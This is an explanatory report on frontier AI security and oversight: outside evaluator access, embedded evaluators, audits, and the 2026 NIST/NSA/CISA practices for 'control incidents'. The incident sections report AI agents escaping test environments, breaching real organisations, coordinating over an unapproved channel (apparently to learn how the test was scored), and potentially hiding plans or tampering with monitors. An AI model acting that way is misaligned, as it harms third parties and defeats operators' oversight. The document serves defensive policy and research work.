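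No developer appears to have published an independent assessment of its security level, but the developers' safety frameworks are public, so outsiders have been able to rate them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the risk-management group SaferAI, scored 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

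These scores cover risk management as a whole, and security is only one part of it. The researchers grouped security measures with safeguards against misuse in a category called risk treatment, where the median score was 21%. They scored whether a framework contained a commitment and did not judge how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, so a developer with strong defences but a vague policy would score badly. The scores are also low partly because the comparison is with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices.

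The ratings are more useful for showing how much freedom the companies kept. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, others could follow without breaking their own rules. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on involving internal auditors.

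SaferAI's researchers also found that some commitments had become weaker between versions, often without a clear explanation. A company may have good reason to revise an unworkable rule, but readers cannot distinguish that from a retreat unless the company lists and justifies its changes. Naming a RAND level would make some retreats easier to spot. For example, a company that changed its commitment from SL4 to SL3 would withdraw its promise to stop most ordinary operations by foreign intelligence services.

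## Giving outside evaluators access without losing the model

SaferAI's researchers could rate the companies' safety frameworks because the frameworks were public. Testing a model, or checking whether a company keeps its promises, requires access that only the company can grant. More access gives an evaluator better evidence but also exposes more of what the company wants to protect.

### Grades of access

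Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call access "black-box" if evaluators can only send a model queries and read its output, which may include its written reasoning. With "grey-box" access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings or fine-tune it. With "white-box" access, they can read and change all of its internal states. Evaluators may also receive information about the model and the company:

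| What evaluators receive | What they can establish |
|---|---|
| Queries to the model as sold | Whether customers can get dangerous help from it with its safeguards on |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could do for somebody who got past the safeguards |
| Written reasoning and logs of past runs | Whether the model failed a task or declined it, and how it has behaved inside the company |
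| Internal states, or the weights themselves | Whether the model has abilities or hidden behaviour that queries did not reveal |
| Internal documents and interviews with staff | Whether the company's claims match its own records |

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing that answer (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). With grey-box access, the evaluator can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word and use these probabilities to calculate the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear.

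Access to a company's documents helps outside evaluators because their test results are hard to interpret without the company's own. OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal findings. METR had to take this on trust because it did not have the full internal reports to compare with its own results.

Evaluators also need time. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but usually too short to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

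In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access to a closed model. They considered grey-box access feasible for developers and unlikely to pose significant security risks.

### Why least privilege conflicts with thorough testing

Least privilege means giving people only the access their work requires. This is hard to apply to an evaluator looking for hidden behaviour because, unlike a payroll clerk, the evaluator often cannot say in advance which checkpoint, log or document will be needed. A company that applies the principle strictly may withhold the evidence that would have exposed a problem.

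Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, proposes organising an evaluation around the developer's specific safety claims. If a developer claims that it monitors all its internal agents, for example, evaluators need the monitoring records and a list of the agents, but not the weights. However, evaluators using this approach may miss problems that no claim covers.

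The company's caution is reasonable because even limited access can reveal a lot. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from its next-word probabilities. A criminal could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry one company's techniques to another.

Each evaluator's computers and accounts also give attackers another way in, as a contractor's access reportedly did in the Mythos Preview case. If five organisations have remote access to a model, and each independently has a 2% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 9.6%. Evaluators can also cause harm by mistake. OpenAI reported that a configuration error in one of Irregular's tests let a model break into a real website.

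Evaluators also have information to protect. A developer that sees the test questions could train its next model on them, and one that watches the testing can learn which weaknesses the evaluators suspect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, argue that results are hard to trust fully unless evaluators have privacy too.

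### Working on the developer's premises

A developer can keep a model off evaluators' computers by having them test it on site. The developer supplies the room, devices and network, and checks what the evaluators take away. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for such visits, including staff screening, escorts, document review rooms and accounts that close automatically.

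Having evaluators work on the developer's systems protects the weights and documents from anyone who breaks into the evaluators' own systems, but it cannot stop an evaluator from remembering an idea. The evaluators also lose some privacy and can use their own tools only if the developer allows it.

A supervised terminal is stricter. Evaluators work on a computer that records every command, or one of the developer's employees watches them, and they can take nothing out without a review. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says that in October 2026 developers and evaluators discussed having employees observe outside teams. Supervision would help catch anyone copying files, but it would also show the developer what the evaluators were investigating before they finished.

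Some material may be too sensitive to show a whole team even under these conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing it to a few members on-site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI model summarise it. A summary protects the details, but the evaluators cannot check what it leaves out. If the developer's own model writes the summary, the evaluators may be relying on the system they are testing.

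### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave could hide the model from the evaluators and the test from the developer. For this purpose, an enclave is a processor's protected area for confidential computing, not a "weight enclave" of the kind in the SL5 draft. A test could work as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluators agree on a testing program, and both inspect its code.
2. The processor loads the program and issues a signed statement identifying the code it is running.
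3. Both sides check the statement. The developer then sends encrypted weights and the evaluators send encrypted questions, which only the enclave can decrypt.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results, such as a score.

The program can also release a digital fingerprint of the weights, so evaluators can later check whether a model with the same weights went on sale. Both sides must still trust the processor's manufacturer.

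With an enclave, evaluators mainly lose the freedom to explore. They can read the transcripts behind an odd score only if the agreement allows it, and they need the developer's approval to run different code. An enclave therefore suits a fixed benchmark much better than red-teaming, in which each attempt depends on the last. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties must be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to run before developers can rely on them at scale.

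In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data its owner does not want to share. NIST and OpenMined plan to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark stays confidential. The agreement does not require developers to use the results. NIST says the work will inform voluntary standards. It gives measuring AI's effect on productivity as an example, so tests of dangerous capabilities may not come first.

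### Government testing

By May 2026, CAISI had testing agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI were first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined that month, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

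The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities and bring in experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. There, a weapons specialist can compare a model's answers with secret information without revealing that information to the developer. However, the public may never see the results, and few outside scientists could check them. If the developer has to install the model in the facility, it has another copy of the weights to protect, although the building is probably better guarded than most offices.

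In August 2026, Semafor reported that White House officials had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, but did not intend to publish the details. The government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. That is 20 to 22 weekdays, about the minimum that the European code suggests.

AI safety advocates criticised the secrecy. Semafor's columnist agreed that secret tests do not inspire confidence, but thought the government had little to hide because the science is immature. He saw the main benefit as early warning of new cyber capabilities, which a government might reasonably keep private. There is a good case for hiding the test questions, but hiding the criteria is harder to justify because outsiders then can't tell what a pass means.

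### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months and can follow a model through training and internal use. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for going beyond tests of a finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

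For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information than evaluators had received in earlier projects. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without the company's permission, but could not make them very robust. An evaluator with only a customer account could not have judged this, because it depends on how each company uses and monitors its agents.

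The first embedded projects vary a good deal. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

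Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the terms of its access to OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff were due to spend six weeks there from early December, reviewing internal tests for behaviour such as deception. They can read models' raw reasoning and many past transcripts. OpenAI provides the devices, approves each team member and decides on requests for further access. It can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, and the agreement bars publication of any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

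These terms protect OpenAI's secrets well, but they could keep the most important findings from the public, because OpenAI's most capable model may be one it has never sold. Transluce has some protection, since it takes no payment from OpenAI, will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

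Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six Apollo staff work with OpenAI. They can query checkpoints and see relevant code and training results, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo would find it hard to check whether OpenAI's stated reason was the real one.

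Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects and the choice of partners but argues that the projects do not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce's description of its access supports this argument. OpenAI calls the projects a first phase and has agreed with Transluce to plan a broader assessment for early 2027.

Control over publication has been the other main dispute. Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, although Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without it. Anthropic told Reuters that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text. Details of how a model works can be both trade secrets and evidence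 of risk, so some conflict is likely even if everyone acts in good faith.

Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

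### The evaluator's own security

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics being tested. It also recommends giving them relevant information about training, internal results and known vulnerabilities. Transluce will use AEF-1 to report the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

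No generally accepted standard appears to exist for how well an evaluator of frontier models must protect the material it receives. Charnock and colleagues recommend safeguards such as encrypted file transfer and records of who opened which file, but they do not name a certificate that evaluators should hold. ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to make legally enforceable commitments to protect clients' information, but it does not specify how strong their defences must be. In practice, the developer sets the requirements in its contract with the evaluator.

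Security requirements for evaluators should depend on what they store. An evaluator that keeps a copy of the weights needs defences as good as the developer's, while one that stores only scores needs much less protection. Few small organisations could reach even SL3, which is a strong reason to leave the weights on the developer's servers.

### A small non-profit and ISO/IEC 27001

Suppose a non-profit with 12 staff wants to test an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, and the developer requires the non-profit to get an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate first. If preparation and the audit take nine months and the developer releases a model every three months, the developer will release three models before the non-profit can start testing.

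The developer is right to worry that somebody could steal the non-profit's login and use a dangerous model. The certificate would be some evidence that the non-profit manages its accounts properly. But the developer can enforce the most useful precautions itself within days, by requiring hardware keys, accepting connections only from approved devices, limiting the number of queries and closing the accounts when the test ends.

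If the non-profit works on the developer's premises and devices, a certificate for its own computers is largely irrelevant, because they never hold the model. If it wants a copy of the weights, the certificate is far too weak a safeguard. Requiring a certificate makes most sense when an evaluator stores confidential documents and transcripts from several developers for years. Even then, the audit must cover the systems that hold them, and the developer should also pay specialists to try to break in.

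Requiring certification could also affect who gets to test models. A large consultancy can more easily afford certification than a non-profit, but it may also do other business with the developer. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. A developer that wants both security and independence could let a non-profit evaluator start work on the developer's premises, using the developer's devices, while the certification audit is under way.

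## AI agents that act outside a test, and the new incident guidance

Rules about logins and premises control what evaluators can do with a model, but a model that uses tools can also cause harm by itself. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said their models had left test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. On October 16, 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents.

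### Why agents fit badly into access rules

Access controls in SP 800-53 mostly allow or deny a request based on who makes it. An agent in a test has a valid account, so any action within its permissions looks authorised. If the tester has granted too much access by mistake, the system cannot detect the mistake.

The catalogue covers insiders who misuse their access, but several of its measures, such as screening, signed agreements and the threat of dismissal, are designed for people and do not deter software. A developer may also run hundreds of copies of an agent at once, and if one copy finds a weakness, the others can use it.

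Tests of hacking ability are especially hard to monitor because the agent's assigned task is to break into computers. A monitor that flagged every attack would raise alarms throughout the test. It has to check whether the target machine belongs to the exercise, since only the target distinguishes a good test result from a real intrusion.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, proposed two categories of incident. In the first, AI is the object of an attack, as when somebody steals a model or poisons its training data. In the second, AI is the subject, and its misuse or malfunction causes harm even though nobody has compromised its security. NIST wrote its existing incident guidance with the first category in mind.

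### The breaches of 2026

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* adds that the models' instructions described an offline simulation. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. In one case, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. Two of the organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

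OpenAI's test with Irregular failed in a similar way. The environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet, and the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to one fault in one test scenario, so one evaluator's mistake affected more than one customer. Johnson also cites a case at Meta, in which an error in the test environment let a model breach an outside firm. These tests lacked a check that the environment was isolated in practice as well as on paper.

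The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was more serious. OpenAI had isolated its agents, but they escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 agent actions. The agents also reached four accounts on four other services. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

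According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on July 11–13, but the company did not discover until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI lacked a second barrier in case the first failed, effective limits on communication between agents, and monitoring that would have alerted staff during the attack.

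Other victims waited much longer to be told. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach of the government's Medicare portal, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. Slow detection, slow investigation or a late decision to tell the victims could explain these delays, but the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

Nobody knows how many such incidents there have been. TechRadar counts roughly 30 that the four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and estimates that the real total is more than 80. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think there could have been hundreds or even thousands. Any count depends on what qualifies as an incident, and the developers had no common definition until October.

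### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed action that compromises the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. The limits can be explicit or implicit. An incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the company.

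"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An action caused by prompt injection, or by a trigger somebody hid in the model during training, therefore counts as instructed even though the operator never wanted it.

In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, an AI system is the source. One event can be both:

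| Event | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights using a stolen login | Yes | No |
| A hidden command in a web page makes an agent delete files | Yes | No |
| An agent breaks into another company's server without instructions | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that its operator did not authorise | Not necessarily | Yes |
| A test machine is connected to the internet by mistake, but the agent never uses the connection | Not necessarily | Near-miss |

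The distinction is useful after an incident because the two causes need different fixes. A developer that finds a hidden command can look for the attacker and improve the screening of what its agents read. If there was no hidden command, the developer has to examine the model's behaviour and the limits placed on it. Finding the cause may require going through everything the agent read before the incident, so staff should stop the agent without waiting to learn the cause.

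The misconfigured tests are harder to classify. In the Irregular test, OpenAI's model was told to attack a target and attacked a real website with that name, so it arguably followed its instructions. These tests probably still qualify under the guidance, because the agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error, and the instructions at least implied that the model should stay within the test environment. The Hugging Face attack is much stronger evidence that models will disregard their operators' limits.

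The definition is also broader in one respect than the category Raunak and Cihon proposed in May, because it does not require harm. An agent that disables its own monitoring and does nothing else has still caused a control incident. A chatbot that harms someone with wrong medical advice has malfunctioned, but this is not a control incident because the chatbot has not exceeded any limit.

### The ten practices

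The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, as The Vanguard USA reports. Besides the Cybersecurity Framework outcomes that the agencies cite, most of the practices have a close relative in SP 800-53:

| Stage | Practice | Closest idea in SP 800-53 |
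|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls | Least privilege (AC-6), boundary protection (SC-7) |
| Prepare | 2. Get staff and organisation ready | Incident training and testing (IR-2, IR-3) |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | System monitoring (SI-4) |
| Detect | 4. Check and protect the monitors | Protection of audit information (AU-9) |
| Respond | 5. Collect and keep evidence | Audit record retention (AU-11) |
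| Respond | 6. Stop the activity | Incident handling (IR-4) |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Recovery and reconstitution (CP-10) |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Supply chain coordination (IR-6(3)) |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Incident reporting (IR-6) |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Public relations (IR-4(15)) |

**Prepare.** The agencies want operators to give agents only the access their tasks need, discard infrastructure after one use, and restrict communication between agents. Where possible, operators should limit each agent's network access with an allowlist, which blocks every destination not on it. They should also look for places where an agent could leave code or messages that outlast its run, and pay particular attention to ways of copying model weights.

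This is familiar security advice, but the agencies go further and say operators should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes frequently. An ordinary company might leave a minor fault until next month because few attackers are likely to come across it, but an agent that makes thousands of attempts in a test may well find it the same day.

Practice 2 covers drills, severity scores, a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and independent auditors. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a training run or test begins. According to the National Law Review, one risk assessment can cover several runs. This limits paperwork, but an assessment made for an early run might not cover a change in a later one.

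**Detect.** Operators should define each agent's boundary and monitor the model, the host computer, the network and the "harness" (the software that connects the model to its tools). They can also plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. The guidance calls these "canaries", a name also used for the strings that benchmark developers put in their files. Agents should have no access to their own logs, and operators should treat a model's output as a possible attack on the system monitoring it.

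The agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems as monitors. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers did almost exactly that because of the volume of data. Anthropic's review found three cases in 141,000 runs. If each case was a single run, a person who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Software has to do most of the searching, but it might have found these cases without any AI judgement by checking a simple record of connections to outside addresses.

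**Respond.** After an incident, the operator should keep the weights, checkpoints, test environment and logs that investigators need, including records of blocked actions. People should verify the key facts, and any model that helps them should come from a different family than the model under investigation. The operator should automatically stop the affected runs and pause similar agents. It must then revoke any credentials the agent obtained and rebuild the environments the agent compromised.

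According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's May workshop pointed out that full records may include sensitive information from prompts and outputs. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to reconcile full record-keeping with their privacy rules before an incident happens.

**Recover.** Before restarting, the operator should rebuild from verified copies, test the monitors and shutdown mechanisms, and confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. One way to check the controls is to replay the recorded actions against the new monitors, which works even if the agent would act differently when run again.

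An incident during training needs extra care because, if a forbidden action earned the model a high score, resuming from the latest checkpoint may preserve the behaviour. Penalising the model for describing a plan to take such an action could teach it to leave the plan out of its written reasoning. The agencies therefore ask developers to design recovery so that it neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect, but doing this reliably is still a research problem.

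Operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even those it only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with their investigators. They should meet any legal reporting duties first, then voluntarily tell CAISSI and NSA about control incidents and near-misses. Where appropriate, they should then disclose publicly as early as feasible. By contrast, the closest SP 800-53 entry on informing the public is mainly about repairing the organisation's reputation.

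The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis, and against treating a reporting duty as a substitute for the ability to respond. Leading developers founded the forum and would have to meet any such deadlines. The point about response is sound anyway, since a prompt report does little good if nobody can stop the agent. The objection to short deadlines is less convincing when an incident has victims, because they need a brief warning long before they need an analysis.

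### Which practices would have mattered

In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, practice 1 would have mattered most. An allowlist containing only the test's own machines would have blocked the real targets, even with the network wrongly connected. The agencies also recommend testing the controls before using them. Trying to open an ordinary website from inside the environment would have taken a few minutes and exposed the mistake.

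Clear instructions, another part of practice 1, would not have been enough, because the models were given a wrong description of their environment. A model told that the whole network is simulated has less reason to stop when it reaches a real company. Monitoring under practice 3 could have limited the damage by flagging the first connection to an outside address. The breaches dated back as far as April, but Anthropic did not disclose them until July 30.

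An allowlist would probably have done less to protect Hugging Face, because the flaw was in a component that was part of the barrier. The relevant parts of Practice 1 are the limits on communication between agents and the assumption that agents will find weaknesses. Practice 6 might also have helped. If OpenAI had stopped the first agents to leave and paused the others, fewer than 700 might have taken part, but that would have required monitors that could detect the escape.

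SC Media's commentary points to a gap between preparation and response. A customer that bought a test may learn months later that the evaluator configured it wrongly, and then needs to know whether its own runs were affected. The commentary suggests that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", which could record the software version, the configuration, who approved it and any later changes. The receipt would also help an evaluator find the victims sooner.

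### Objections to the guidance

The practices are voluntary, and several depend on the company's own judgment. For now, each developer decides which actions are "significant", because the agencies list severity scores for incidents as future work. The developer's leaders also decide how much risk is acceptable. This would make it hard for an outsider to show that a company had failed to follow the guidance.

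Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, writing in the National Law Review, nevertheless expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. They think the new definitions will also appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Their firm would benefit if companies sought legal advice on this, and no court appears to have used the document yet.

A co-founder of Mitiga, which sells cloud security and incident response, objects in TechRadar that the agencies wrote for laboratories and neglected the organisations that agents attack. None of the known victims was training or testing an agent when attacked. Most of the ten alternative practices he proposes concern the kinds of records and accounts that companies like Mitiga monitor.

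Still, his example of disappearing evidence is persuasive. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia after 84 days, which would have left such an organisation six days to save its earliest records of the breach. Google took four months, by which time those records would have been gone for about a month. Practice 8 calls for developers to notify victims, but organisations that want to be ready have to decide for themselves how long to keep their logs.

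He also criticises the treatment of identity. The four layers that the agencies want operators to monitor omit the accounts, tokens and permissions through which an agent acts in other companies' services. Those services keep their own records of what an account did, and an agent confined to its permissions there cannot alter those records. The criticism is slightly overstated, because practice 6 covers revoking credentials and the document cites a NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. But practice 6 applies only to credentials the laboratory controls, so an outside organisation that issued an agent a login has to cancel it itself.

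Critics also told Congress and the press that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, for outside checks, and asked why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. An attack like the one on Hugging Face calls for both the firms' greater experience of tracing intrusions and the research groups' greater knowledge of how models behave.

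### NIST's plans for incident response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response, and replaced an edition from August 2012. It is a profile of the Cybersecurity Framework that fits incident response into an organisation's wider management of cyber risk. It applies to every kind of organisation and does not deal specifically with AI agents that exceed their instructions.

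The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately cover AI systems whose reasoning nobody can observe. If responders cannot tell how far a problem extends, they may shut down much more than necessary. The institute proposes judging AI systems partly on whether operators can see what the systems are doing and contain them.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the publication of IR 8621 on November 2. The report summarises the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants, and sets out NIST's plans. NIST is considering a Part A of SP 800-61 on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A control incident that harmed no computer system would fit better in Part B, which is the less certain of the two.

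NIST also plans to consider changes to its guidance on logs (SP 800-92) and on sharing threat information (SP 800-150). Task Group 8 of NIST's AI consortium works on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment, and its members commented on the ten practices before publication. The road map sets no deadlines. The last revision of SP 800-61 came more than 12 years after the previous one, but NIST could issue separate guidance on agents much sooner, as it did in October.

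### Identity and authorization for AI agents

An agent often works through an employee's account or a shared one. The logs then don't show who did what, and suspending the account also stops the employee from working. Giving each agent its own identity solves both problems and lets the company grant the agent fewer permissions than the person it works for.

Agents commonly prove their permissions with tokens, digital passes that a service accepts until they expire or somebody cancels them. Stopping the agent's program does not cancel its tokens. If the agent has copied a 30-day token to another machine, a program there may be able to use it until it expires. A 15-minute token limits the danger, but the agent then has to keep requesting new ones, and the system that issues them has to be able to refuse those requests.

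ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the May workshop wanted better management of such "non-human" identities. They also discussed containing an agent according to its permissions, which means listing every service it can reach and withdrawing its access to each. This requires an accurate record of the agent's permissions before an incident, and it may miss credentials that the agent obtained from someone else.

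In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems with industry, published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The center asked for comments on a possible project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper set no requirements, and IR 8621, published nine months later, still lists revoking credentials and using permissions to contain agents as areas that need more attention.

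## Independent audits of safety and security claims

The October guidance on control incidents recommends independent auditors. About two weeks earlier, six technology companies had pledged at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That wording lets a company choose between two services. An evaluator tests a model and reports the results. An auditor checks whether a company's statement is true or whether the company meets a standard, and says how confident readers can be in that conclusion.

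### The parts of an audit

Suppose a laboratory claims that only 20 employees can read the weights of its best model. An auditor first needs criteria that settle, for example, whether "can read" includes an administrator who could grant herself access. The auditor then gathers evidence by comparing the access settings with the staff list and asking an employee outside the group to try to open the file. The auditor must be independent of the laboratory and state a degree of confidence in the conclusion. Accountants distinguish "reasonable assurance", a positive opinion that a statement is correct, from "limited assurance", which means only that they found no reason to doubt it.

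Evaluations, inspections and certifications answer different questions about the same laboratory:

| Service | Example | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Testing whether the model can plan a cyber attack | Scores or other findings about the model |
| Inspection | Checking whether the room that holds the weights meets building rules | A report on the room at that time |
| Certification | Deciding whether a product meets a published standard | A certificate, usually for a limited period |
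| Audit | Checking whether only 20 people can read the weights | An opinion on the claim, with a degree of confidence |

ISO/IEC 17020 sets requirements for inspection bodies, which examine a product, process, service or installation and decide whether it meets specific requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones. The 2012 edition recognises three types of inspection body. Type A is independent of the organisations it inspects, but types B and C can belong to the organisation whose work they inspect. A laboratory could therefore truthfully say that an accredited body had inspected the system storing its model weights, even if the inspectors were its own staff.

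ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. Bodies that certify management systems, such as those under ISO/IEC 27001, follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 instead. Under ISO/IEC 17065, someone who did not carry out the assessment must decide whether to grant the certificate. Certifiers also call their visits audits, because the visits supply the evidence for that decision.

### What auditors would examine

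In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify AI companies' safety and security claims and compare the companies' practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

They argue that auditors should assess the whole company because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A company might submit its best-controlled product and leave out a riskier internal model. It might give a model a new tool after the audit, or combine components that are safe separately but dangerous together. It might protect its customer service well and its training cluster badly, like the certified laboratory whose training cluster lay outside the audit's scope.

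The paper has more than 40 authors, several of whom work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI companies. These organisations could gain work if developers adopted the proposal. Their experience also makes them well placed to know what evidence developers withhold.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. An AAL describes the strength of the audit rather than the safety of the laboratory, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a laboratory's security was poor.

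| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, written reasoning, company statements, some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples, sustained concealment |
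| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, complete computing records, authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated |

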